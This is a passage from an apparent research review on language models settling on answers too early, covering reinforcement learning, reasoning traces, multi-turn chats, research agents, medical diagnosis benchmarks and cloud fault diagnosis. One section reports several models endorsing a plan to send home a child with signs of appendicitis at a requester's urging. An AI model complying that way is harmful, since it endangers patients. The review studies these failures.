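In one experiment, small models were trained to trace a chain of variables to a target. Working forwards, the model had to choose between two branches that looked equally good, and the training examples showed only the right one. As training went on, pass@1 rose but pass@k fell for large k, because the model became highly confident even when it picked the wrong branch. When the examples instead worked backwards from the target, which involves no such choice, pass@k stayed close to 100%.

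How the examples are arranged also matters. Nguyen and colleagues used a set of mathematics solutions that was half verbal and half computer code. Pass@k for large k eventually fell sharply when each problem appeared in only one style, but stayed fairly stable when each appeared in both, even though the overall mix was the same.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could still produce the lost answers by making them start each attempt with one of the eight most likely opening tokens, chosen at random. This recovered much of the lost coverage on school mathematics, and for 8 to 32 attempts it worked better than raising the temperature. Like Hou and Tang's shuffling, it changes where the model starts, not how randomly it writes. The failure of higher temperatures in Yue and colleagues' test therefore doesn't prove that the missing answers were gone. However, Nguyen and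 colleagues tried this method only on two small fine-tuned models, so it may not work after heavy reinforcement learning.

### Hundreds of attempts, a handful of solutions

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model finds one correct answer or fifty, which limits its use for anyone who wants a choice of options. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ, which is 1 minus the sum of squared shares in the breadth formula. For Qwen2.5-3B, this chance fell after reinforcement learning in 14 of 15 comparisons. The number of programming problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

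A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also produced little variety. It answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts per problem missed most of the known solutions in several kinds of task. The programming problems had several hundred accepted solutions on average, and about 500 attempts found between one and four.

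These solutions are lost in the second sense, but d'Aliberti and colleagues didn't cue them, so they may not be lost in the third. A model that colours every graph correctly could probably also finish a colouring that has a few colours filled in. But the difference between the two senses hardly matters to someone who only repeats the request. Mixing answers from two models covered more solutions than either gave alone. This is consistent with Hou and Tang's finding that models often share defaults, because two models can agree on most problems and still differ on enough to cover more solutions together.

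The feedback described earlier, which makes a common answer more common, also makes the loss hard to reverse. A solution that no longer appears in the model's attempts earns no reward, so nothing makes it more likely again. To counter this, d'Aliberti and colleagues save one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. For the smallest model, this raised pass@8 by 90% relative to one standard method and gave 1.9 times the effective number of solutions. The method can't preserve a solution that the model never finds during training.

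They also took eight answers to a problem, then removed something the answers might depend on, such as an ingredient from a meal plan. The models trained with saved solutions were more likely than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to have a valid answer left among the eight. When none was left, they needed fewer further attempts to find a new one. Similarly, a clinic manager might collect eight suggestions and then learn that the appointment book can't change. If all eight were forms of same-day scheduling, she would have to start again.

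## How does an early conclusion steer the reasoning after it?

A model that starts with a wrong answer may correct itself as it reasons, or it may converge prematurely and use the rest of its reasoning to support that answer.

Jo (*Committed Before Reasoning*, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, whether a person who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to get there too. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Letting it reason at length first hardly helped. In one run, its reasoning covered walking speed, the weather, effort and, briefly, where the car might be parked, but it still recommended walking.

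Such a consistent mistake doesn't prove that the model decided before it reasoned. To look for an earlier decision, Jo used a second model that can answer questions about the numbers Qwen computes as it processes text. Just before the recommendation appeared, the second model's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. Those 15 runs included five of the six that ended with "drive". But 22 runs were too few to tell whether the leaning towards walking was there from the start or grew as Qwen reasoned.

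### The commitment model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe early commitment in three steps:

1. The model draws a first hypothesis, with probabilities that depend on the question.
2. It writes its reasoning token by token. Each token depends on the question, the hypothesis and the reasoning so far, so text that fits the hypothesis is more likely than text that contradicts it.
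3. It reads the question and the finished reasoning, then gives an answer and a level of confidence.

On this account, longer reasoning adds support for the first hypothesis, which raises the model's confidence without making the hypothesis more likely to be right. Suppose the first hypothesis is right 60% of the time, and the model's stated confidence rises from 65% to 90% as it writes. Accuracy stays at 60%, so its overconfidence grows from 5 percentage points to 30.

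Language models do generate each token based on the earlier text. The separate first hypothesis is an idealization, since a model's opening words serve as the hypothesis and may not name an answer. The strongest assumption is that later reasoning never replaces a wrong hypothesis, and Hiremath and Hiremath concede that in real models it sometimes does.

Their own test only partly supports the commitment model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with the most. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 percentage points to 25, but under the commitment model it should have grown. Some results did fit the commitment model. Accuracy fell from 73% with brief reasoning to 65% with a medium amount, and some wrong answers recurred at more than one amount of reasoning.

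The study's data are weak. Only 42% of replies were usable, and a model may be less likely to give a usable confidence figure when it is unsure. The study also reports calibration errors of 0.015 to 0.104, but by its own definitions these errors should be at least as large as the gap between confidence and accuracy, which was never below 0.24.

### Finding the point where an answer settles

Researchers usually detect whether a model settled on an answer early by cutting off its reasoning at several points and making it answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after a tenth of the reasoning, the rest probably didn't determine that answer. Hou and Tang let the model continue reasoning from each cut, which shows which answer it will probably reach. That answer can differ from the one it would give immediately.

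Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three open-weight models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning in that model, but often only 13% to 23% of the way through in Gemma 4. After the jump, the models still wrote sentences that seemed to question or recheck the answer, but these rarely changed it.

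To test whether the later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The final answer stayed the same 61% of the time when they altered the text before the jump, and 95% of the time when they altered the text after it. The difference is large, though the comparison is slightly unfair because in the first case they also removed the later text, which might have repaired some of the damage.

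The reasoning before the jump mattered, since in many runs the model confidently favoured a different answer for a while and then dropped it. However, different runs on the same mathematics problem mostly passed through the same intermediate answers. The median overlap between two runs was 0.71, where 1 means identical sets. Someone who reads several runs in search of alternatives may therefore find few new ones.

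These results can't show how often a model has its answer from the start, because Scalena and colleagues excluded runs in which reasoning added little. An early answer may also be right, in which case the remaining text only wastes tokens.

### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether settling on an answer early is associated with bad reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, made the model answer several times at each point, and recorded the share of answers that matched the final one. If that share rises steadily, its rank correlation with position in the text is close to 1. They counted a correlation below 0.4 as premature confidence.

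Another model, o3-mini, then checked the reasoning for flaws, such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The average number of flaws per answer, for two models with 32 billion parameters, was:

| Questions | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

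The difference is large for common-sense questions and small for science and stories. On the common-sense questions, it also appears among correct answers. With a slightly stricter cut-off of 0.5, the checker found flaws in 12.5% of the prematurely confident correct answers and 3.7% of the other correct answers.

The most frequent flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as one would expect if the model had settled on the answer in advance. But the paper's main example is doubtful. The question is which ideas a man called James might not like. The model reasons that he would probably favour "control model", then answers "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, although ruling out an idea that James would favour seems consistent with the question. The checker may have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

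A model may also be confident early because the question is easy. An easy question requires little careful reasoning, so flaws in the model's text may not harm the answer. The correlation is better evidence that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer than that the answer is wrong.

### Why rewards can reinforce early guesses

Gai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on hard problems could make a model more prematurely confident, even though early guesses rarely succeed on such problems. They studied this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 467, 55 and 524 can reach 936 with (467 + 524) − 55.

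They explain the result by reasoning utility, which is how much accuracy the model gains by building up to an answer gradually, and reasoning accessibility, which is how readily it does so early in training. Hard problems often have high utility but low accessibility. If the model seldom works through a hard problem step by step, training can seldom reward it for doing so, just as training seldom rewards correct answers that are rare.

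Results from pairs of Countdown tasks that differed mainly in one of these quantities fit the explanation, but there were only four tasks. Model size may matter too. Among three Qwen3 base models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, the larger ones were more often prematurely confident about chemistry questions.

The remedy changes the reward. During training, the software cuts each attempt at six points and records c, the share of forced answers that are correct. It then computes

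penalty = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

where c₂₀, for example, is the share after 20% of the reasoning. Training subtracts a multiple of this penalty from the attempt's usual reward signal. If the six shares are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the penalty is −0.74, which amounts to a sizeable bonus. If they are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, it is −0.09, so the attempt gets almost no bonus despite ending in the same correct answer.

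Penalizing early confidence raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on hard Countdown problems from 19.1% to 61.1%. Part of the gain came from partial credit, since an attempt can earn a bonus for reaching the right answer along the way even if it ends on a wrong one. When Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to correct attempts, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42, so discouraging early confidence seems to account for more than half of the improvement.

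The gains were much smaller elsewhere, at 2.2 points on easy Countdown problems, 2.9 on hard mathematics and 2.9 to 5.8 on science questions. The method also needs problems with known answers and up to 60 extra forced answers per attempt. Most requests for options, such as ways to shorten a clinic's waits, have no known answer, so the method can help with them only if the habit of gradual reasoning carries over from problems that do.

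### Does a wrong start cause the wrong answer?

Settling on an answer early could be a symptom of a hard problem rather than the cause of failure. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images by scoring every option before the reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead.

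In the wrong answers that Pan and colleagues examined, the correct option was slightly ahead on average before the model reasoned, at 0.285 against 0.268. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by about the same margin, and it kept the lead. So the reasoning itself seems to have introduced some of these errors. However, a wrong option had to finish ahead because the analysis covered only wrong answers, and they don't report how often an early lead belongs to the right option.

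They also kept the reasoning but replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. The correct option lost more support than the wrong one did, so the original image was still supporting the correct option. Their fix keeps the reasoning unchanged and makes the model draw more on relevant parts of the image when it writes the final answer. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five tests. Some early errors can therefore be corrected at the last step, though most remained.

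The best causal evidence comes from *TopoBench*, a set of grid puzzles on which Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a model a bad start. First they had another model label the errors in 455 failed attempts by DeepSeek V3.2. Premature commitment, in which the model adopted a provably wrong position and kept building on it for at least three steps, appeared in 32% of them. Near-identical repeated reasoning appeared in 33%, and moves that broke the rules in only 4%.

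They then gave the model the first 15% or so of a correct solution, either intact or with one of these errors added. For premature commitment, they replaced the correct opening with a wrong path that broke no obvious rule:

| Added error | Bridges puzzles | Undead puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path from the first move | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| A move that breaks the rules | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
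| Repeated reasoning | no clear change | no clear change |

A wrong start therefore does harm, while going round in circles seems to be a harmless side effect of searching. The two errors were about equally common, so judging them by frequency alone would have been misleading. The experiment covered one model and two kinds of puzzle, and a wrong path that researchers insert may differ from one the model would choose.

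Prompting didn't solve the problem. Maniparambil and colleagues tried eleven prompts that included worked examples, planning instructions or demonstrations of recovering from mistakes. None clearly improved results on hard Bridges puzzles, and most made them worse.

### When longer reasoning loses a correct answer

Longer reasoning is not always safer than settling early, because a model can reach a correct answer and then abandon it. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured this at 379 points where a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters would have answered a mathematics problem correctly if stopped. They let the model continue four times from each point, and its accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, so the loss came from the other 31.

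A model should decide whether to stop reasoning by comparing the probability that its current answer is right with the probability that its final answer will be right. Suppose two attempts each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but the current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first and 25% in the second. The model should stop the first attempt and continue the second. It couldn't distinguish between them by forecasting only the final result.

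Earlier reports that accuracy falls as models reason longer may have overstated the harm from longer reasoning. Suppose three of four attempts have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the attempts still running drops from 75% to 50%, though no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in accuracy, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, attempts that were still running improved by 20.0 points, but the average lost 24.4 points because successful attempts finished and were no longer counted, so accuracy appeared to fall.

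Even a perfect rule that stopped each attempt at its best point would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smaller model and 2.5 for the larger. It would also have saved 39% of the tokens, so stopping early is more useful for reducing computation than for improving accuracy. Both models were small and were tested on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the results could differ for larger models or open-ended questions.

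One of their experiments also counts against the commitment model. At 90 points where the language model had a correct answer, they inserted a false correction, a sentence stating that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it could continue reasoning, almost the same as without the false correction.

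This seems to conflict with *TopoBench*, where a wrong start lowered accuracy considerably. The results probably differ because the mathematics model could return to sound reasoning earlier in its text, while the puzzle model's text contained only the wrong path. A wrong conclusion may be hardest to recover from when it comes before any evidence for an alternative.

### Early answers in conversation

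People often give a model the facts a little at a time, which encourages it to answer before it has them all. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered will probably have said three hours, and that answer is still in the conversation when the new fact arrives.

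Laban and Hayashi found that when instructions were split across several turns of a conversation, models guessed at missing details, offered full solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on those solutions. Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged 90% with complete instructions and 65% with split ones, even though the split version gave them several chances to answer and ended as soon as any answer was right. Most of the drop came from inconsistency between runs rather than from weaker best results.

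Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, reply that the models can do these tasks but misjudge what the user wants. A model has no way to detect that more facts are coming, and many users would rather have an attempt than a series of questions. Both explanations may be partly right. Misjudging the request can explain why a model answers early, but it doesn't fully explain why the early answer persists after the user has supplied the remaining facts.

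*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that newer models still have the problem. Chen and colleagues trained small models to respond to instructions split across messages as the same models would respond to complete ones, which brought performance to 92–100% of the single-message level. This supports Liu and colleagues' view that the models already had the ability.

Facts that the clinic manager adds later may therefore not fully displace the model's first suggestion. If she asks for ways to cut waits, gets a plan for same-day appointments, and only then mentions that the appointment book can't change, she may get a modified version of the same plan. Starting a new conversation with all the facts in one message removes the early answer from the model's input.

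A model that asks questions can also settle on one answer early and ask only about that. With 16 possible answers, a question that divides them evenly leaves eight, whatever the reply, while asking "Is it this one?" usually leaves 15. *Query Your Way Out* (2026) found that three open-weight reasoning models playing guessing games fixed on specific candidates early and then asked questions to confirm them.

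Rejecting early answers is one possible fix. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When* (2026), the software rejected any answer to a logic problem with three missing facts until the model had asked three questions. Models then asked more questions than the rule required. Longer reasoning alone may not be enough. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), it did little to stop models from acting before a user's stated conditions were met.

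### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools, such as a search engine. An early conclusion can do more harm for an agent because it influences what the agent searches for, and therefore which evidence it sees.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of early commitment in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B. The model answered 100 questions ten times each by searching and reading documents. The researchers compared its internal activity at the fourth step across the ten runs of each question. The more similar the activity was, the less the runs tended to vary in length later (correlation −0.35). The pattern also appeared in two other models and on another set of questions.

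Document similarity was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for the full text the runs had read, internal similarity predicted almost nothing. The runs may have converged largely because they had found the same evidence, which is often desirable. On the harder half of the questions, internal similarity had no link to run length.

Similar internal activity also didn't mean the answer was correct. The similarity was about as high on 21 questions where the agent kept giving the same wrong answer as on those it usually got right. This comparison is weakened by the possibility that some of the "wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently. The agent was right every time on 64 of the 100 questions by one marking method, and consistently right on 89 by a more lenient method used later in the paper.

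At the third step, Mehta and Datta also told the agent to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when it was given filler text of the same length, but they were no more accurate. Mehta and Datta note that their measure detects stability and can't show whether the agent settled on a strategy too soon. Agreement among repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that the agent has considered the alternatives.

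### DeepRewind: blocking and undoing commitments

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to stop research agents from accepting conclusions too soon. The system works alongside an existing agent that searches the web and writes reports. It keeps a graph whose nodes include sources, pieces of evidence, claims, competing hypotheses, commitments and draft passages. Links record which items support, contradict or depend on others.

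In the paper's example, an agent is comparing two ways to run a carbon-neutral electricity grid. One hypothesis favours renewables with storage, and the other a mix that includes nuclear power. The graph gives them probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. Before the agent adopts renewables as its conclusion, a separate model predicts how the graph would change. DeepRewind scores three things from 0 to 1:

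- **Narrowing** is how much the commitment would concentrate belief on fewer hypotheses, measured as a fall in entropy.
- **Information loss** is the share of the evidence on the claim that contradicts it, weighted by strength and reliability.
- **Repair cost** reflects how many later claims, plans and draft passages the agent would have to withdraw or redo.

It also estimates coverage, the chance that later research would expose a mistake. The risk is then

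risk = (narrowing + information loss + repair cost) / 3 × (1 − coverage)

DeepRewind blocks the commitment if the risk exceeds 0.35, or if the evidence for and against the claim is substantial and nearly balanced. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, their average is 0.5. The risk is then 0.25 when coverage is 0.5, so the agent may commit, but it rises to 0.40 when coverage is 0.2, and the agent may not. In the electricity example, DeepRewind recommends waiting and searching for evidence about extreme weather and long-term storage.

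After the agent commits to a claim, DeepRewind checks each new piece of evidence against it. If the evidence contradicts the claim reliably and strongly, and belief in the claim falls below 0.5, DeepRewind withdraws the commitment and marks the passages that depend on it as out of date. It keeps findings that have independent support. This rollback requires no further model calls.

With GPT-4o as the agent, evidence collected later in the same run invalidated 31.7% of accepted commitments without DeepRewind and 13.1% with it. Most of the reduction came from blocking, which lowered the figure to 14.5% on its own. Rollback alone lowered it only to 31.2%, but the measure still counts a bad commitment after the agent has undone it. Rollback did improve the reports. On one benchmark, they contained 16.2% of the reference findings with neither mechanism, 17.8% with rollback alone, 19.0% with blocking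 alone and 19.6% with both.

DeepRewind made 4.8 extra model calls per task on average and took only 14% longer. It helped most when the agent began with the least plausible of five beliefs, reducing invalidated commitments from 46.4% to 20.2%.

The measure counts only mistakes that the agent's own research exposes, so a wrong conclusion that the agent never investigates further looks sound. Abaskohi and colleagues also had no correct values to check the predicted risks against, and they chose the best of a few settings, which may make the results look better than they should. They describe cases where reliable but incomplete evidence made a commitment look safe, and others where a missing link in the graph left an outdated passage in place.

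GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four agents, identified 36.5% of the reference findings on one benchmark and 31.8% on the other. Controlling early commitments raised these shares to 40.3% and 35.6%, so it recovered only a small part of what the agents had missed.

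## What happens when a model settles too early on a diagnosis or a fault?

Doctors and computer engineers both work from lists of possible causes. Doctors call theirs a differential diagnosis. If the list leaves out the right cause, a patient may go home with an untreated illness, or a website may stay down while engineers repair the wrong part.

Premature closure, the medical name for settling too early, can mean several things. Hu and colleagues distinguish three faults that can occur separately:

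- The model is too confident in a wrong diagnosis.
- The model doesn't recognise that it should ask a question, decline to answer or refer the patient to someone else.
- The model favours common diagnoses over other plausible ones.

Better confidence estimates would address overconfidence, training in when to ask questions would address a failure to ask them, and covering more of the plausible diagnoses would address a bias towards common ones. Of the three problems, this bias most directly affects which options the model lists. It is also hard to measure, because somebody has to decide which diagnoses were plausible.

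### When the right answer is missing from the list

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested what five models do when every listed answer is wrong. They took 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which follows the style of US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They deleted the correct choice from half of the questions and mixed these with the intact ones. They prompted the models to select the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate.

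The models still picked an answer to between 53% and 82% of the questions that had no correct choice. A second prompt, the safety prompt, added that they must abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model picked an answer when it should have abstained:

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
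|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

The safety prompt lowered the average from about 70% to about 48% on both collections. For four of the models, accuracy on the intact questions fell by only 1 percentage point on average. Grok 3 improved the most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right, so some of its improvement probably came from abstaining more often in general.

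These rates may overstate how often the models mistook a wrong answer for a correct one. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and once the best option is removed, the second best may be defensible. A model that follows "select the best answer" literally could also pick the least bad option without classifying it as correct.

Habit may be part of the explanation. Psychologists call the tendency to keep using a practised method, as in Luchins's water-jar experiments, the Einstellung effect. Nearly every multiple-choice question in a model's training data presumably has a correct option, so choosing one of the options is almost always appropriate. The altered questions are a rare exception. The parallel is only suggestive, because Luchins compared people with and without practice, while Handler and colleagues had no models without exam practice to compare.

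The multiple-choice test measures whether a model accepts a deficient list, not whether it would leave out the right diagnosis when writing its own. A model that picks a wrong option here might name the right illness immediately if it weren't given any choices.

### Answering without enough information

Handler and colleagues also gave the models open-ended questions. They chose 861 conversations from HealthBench, a collection with scoring criteria written by doctors. In 361 of these, doctors had judged that the model needed more context. Another 250 involved uncertainty that the model should have acknowledged or reduced, and the last 250 contained enough information for a direct answer. The researchers added 191 adversarial requests, which doctors had written to provoke overconfident or unsafe replies. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply committed too early:

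| Model | HealthBench, ordinary prompt | HealthBench, safety prompt | Adversarial, ordinary prompt | Adversarial, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 16% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25% | 19% | 59% | 51% |
| Grok 3 | 24% | 16% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 28% | 77% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45% | 38% | 91% | 82% |

With the ordinary prompt, the averages were 30% and 78%. The 30% includes the 250 questions where a direct answer was appropriate and so couldn't count as premature. Without those, the average is about 42%.

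When context was missing, the models committed too early an average of 19% of the time if the case was potentially urgent and 81% of the time if it seemed low-risk. They seem to react much more to signs of danger than to missing facts.

On HealthBench, the safety prompt lowered the rate by 4 to 8 percentage points, a smaller improvement than on the multiple-choice questions. It didn't make the models too cautious. When a question contained enough information, they asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere in an average of 3.5% of replies with either prompt.

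These figures can't be used to count omitted diagnoses, because a reply with a longer list of possible causes can score lower. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave little other information. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail, gave interim advice and then recommended follow-up care. This reply met few of the doctors' criteria and scored 0.08. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 scored 0.75 after mentioning possible causes only briefly, telling the patient to see a healthcare provider and explaining when to seek emergency care.

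In an adversarial case, a five-year-old had three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, a fever and several physical signs of appendicitis. The models were asked to write notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics and an appointment the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 signalled the risk but went along with the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. A model that names appendicitis and still discharges the child has made the diagnosis but followed an unsafe instruction, which calls for a different remedy from a wider search for diagnoses.

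The models' rankings also changed with the test. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to pick a wrong option from a list and the least likely to comply with an adversarial request, so a single score for premature closure would be misleading. GPT-5.4 was also the judge on HealthBench, which is a reason for some caution about its low rate there, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with it fairly well (0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

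### Blood-disease cases in three rounds

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to counting missing diagnoses. The study tested 32 models on 20 invented but realistic cases, most of them involving blood cancers that had returned or resisted treatment. Each case had three rounds, from a first outpatient visit through a hospital stay to the final test results. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to an answer made up of a main diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

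A judging model scored the alternatives by comparing them with a specialist's list. If the specialist listed four and the tested model matched two fully and one partly, it scored 2.5 out of 4, or 63%. Models could list at least ten alternatives without a penalty, so a lack of space doesn't explain low scores.

The average score was 66.6% for the main diagnosis but only 43.6% for the alternatives, the weakest part for all 32 models. This suggests that many plausible diagnoses were left off the list, although Braitsch and colleagues warn that specialists disagree more about alternatives than about the main diagnosis. The scoring could also be too generous, because the judge labelled each item separately and may have given credit for two versions of the same diagnosis.

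The models requested less information as the cases went on:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of available information obtained | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Fully correct main diagnoses | 49% | 45% | 42% |

Several models made only one or two requests in the last round, so they never obtained the genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should get. Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't prove that extra requests would improve a particular model's score, since stronger models may be better at choosing what to request.

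A model can settle too early even after listing the right diagnosis. In one case, a 70-year-old man had a new dark lump on his left ankle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began by listing seven possible diagnoses. Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with HIV, came first, and the correct diagnosis, lymphoma of the skin, came sixth. The man was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, which doctors give to prevent infections in people with weak immune systems. The model inferred that he had HIV, attributed his low blood counts to it and stayed with Kaposi sarcoma for the whole round.

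The patient didn't have HIV. Doctors also prescribe these drugs after chemotherapy or a transplant, and his lymphoma had come back. The mistake was understandable, because the models didn't get his detailed treatment history until the third round, and only six of them got the first round right. Claude needed to consider a second explanation for the drugs. Asking it for a longer list wouldn't have helped, because lymphoma was already on its list.

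In another case, a 56-year-old woman had a feverish lung illness after a stem cell transplant. Qwen3 Next 80B dealt sensibly with the infection but did not recognise, in any of the three rounds, that her original bone marrow disease had returned. The model's first diagnosis was correct, but it stopped looking once it had one good explanation, which doctors call search satisficing. A list of rival diagnoses can encourage this mistake because it implies that only one can be true.

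### Do early errors persist?

Braitsch and colleagues also compared the first and last diagnoses in 630 model-case pairs. Of the 323 diagnoses that started out wrong or only partly right, 66% were still not fully correct at the end. They interpret this as anchoring, in which a first impression holds back later revisions, and say that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones. Their counts show a smaller difference, because 49% of the 307 diagnoses that started out correct stayed correct.

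The standard for a correct answer also rose from round to round. "Acute leukaemia" could count as fully correct in the first round, while the last round required the exact subtype, often with the risk group or treatment history. Most of the diagnoses that became worse were still partly right and lacked only this detail. Harder cases would also tend to produce errors in both rounds, even if the first answer had no influence on the last.

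Some models corrected most of their early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected only one of 14. These numbers are small.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 1,008 pieces of reasoning from the 17 models that showed it in full. It rated 91% as high quality and found errors such as anchoring or search satisficing in only 9%. More than half of final diagnoses across all the models were not fully correct, so these visible errors can explain only some of the failures. A model can reason well about the results it has and still get the diagnosis wrong because it never requested the most important one.

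### Faults in cloud software

In the cloud software study, Riddell and colleagues counted missing options more directly. A cloud system consists of many connected programs, so a fault in one can cause alarms in several others. They gave six open-weight models the alarms from 300 known faults in two such systems and asked for the three most likely causes. They counted a cause as correct if the model named both the faulty component and the type of fault.

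Even in the best results, most lists left out the right cause. Qwen 3 32B included it in 36% of its lists for the smaller system and 9% for the larger one, compared with 6% and 0.4% for random guessing. Its first choice was correct in 31% and 4% of cases, so the other two options added only about five percentage points. Current commercial models would probably do better, since the study tested only models that companies can run on their own machines, the largest of which had 104 billion parameters.

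The requirement to give three causes may also have produced some filler. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often added a second or third cause that the evidence did not support. A list of three causes is therefore weak evidence that a model searched widely.

To find out what went wrong, they had GPT-5 check 3,073 records of the models' work for their 16 types of reasoning failure. It had to mark anchoring in either of two situations:

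- **Too few alternatives.** The model considered fewer than two reasonable alternatives, for example by blaming high memory use without considering the network or the disk, despite relevant alarms.
- **Abandoned checks.** The model planned to explore other possibilities but dropped the plan without a good reason, for example by saying that it should check three components and then checking only one.

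This definition covers the model's search as well as its final list of causes. A model that names three causes can still be anchored if it investigated only one.

GPT-5 found anchoring in about 4% of records when models received all the information and answered at once, 24% when they investigated step by step with software tools, and 18% when they wrote a plan first. The difference doesn't prove that tools cause anchoring, because GPT-5 could mark it only when a model had an opportunity to explore, and models that answer at once have fewer opportunities. Models that answered at once were often at least as accurate in finding the fault as models that used the other two methods.

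When GPT-5 marked anchoring, the model's answers were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be correct, a relative drop of at least 45%. Choosing evidence arbitrarily and failing to revise a contradicted claim had similarly strong links to wrong answers. These are associations, so difficult faults may cause both the anchoring and the errors. Two researchers checked 30 of the records and the agreement score was 0.92, so GPT-5's labels seem fairly reliable.

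### Remedies for a fixed diagnosis

Models sometimes searched more widely when they had less information. When Riddell and colleagues repeated their tests without the alarms about calls between programs, accuracy often improved, by up to about 7 percentage points for identifying the full cause. With those alarms present, models often concentrated on which programs called each other and overlooked other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine. Removing the system's performance measurements or text logs usually made the answers worse, so the benefit came from removing information that distracted the models. An engineer may not be able to tell in advance which information that is.

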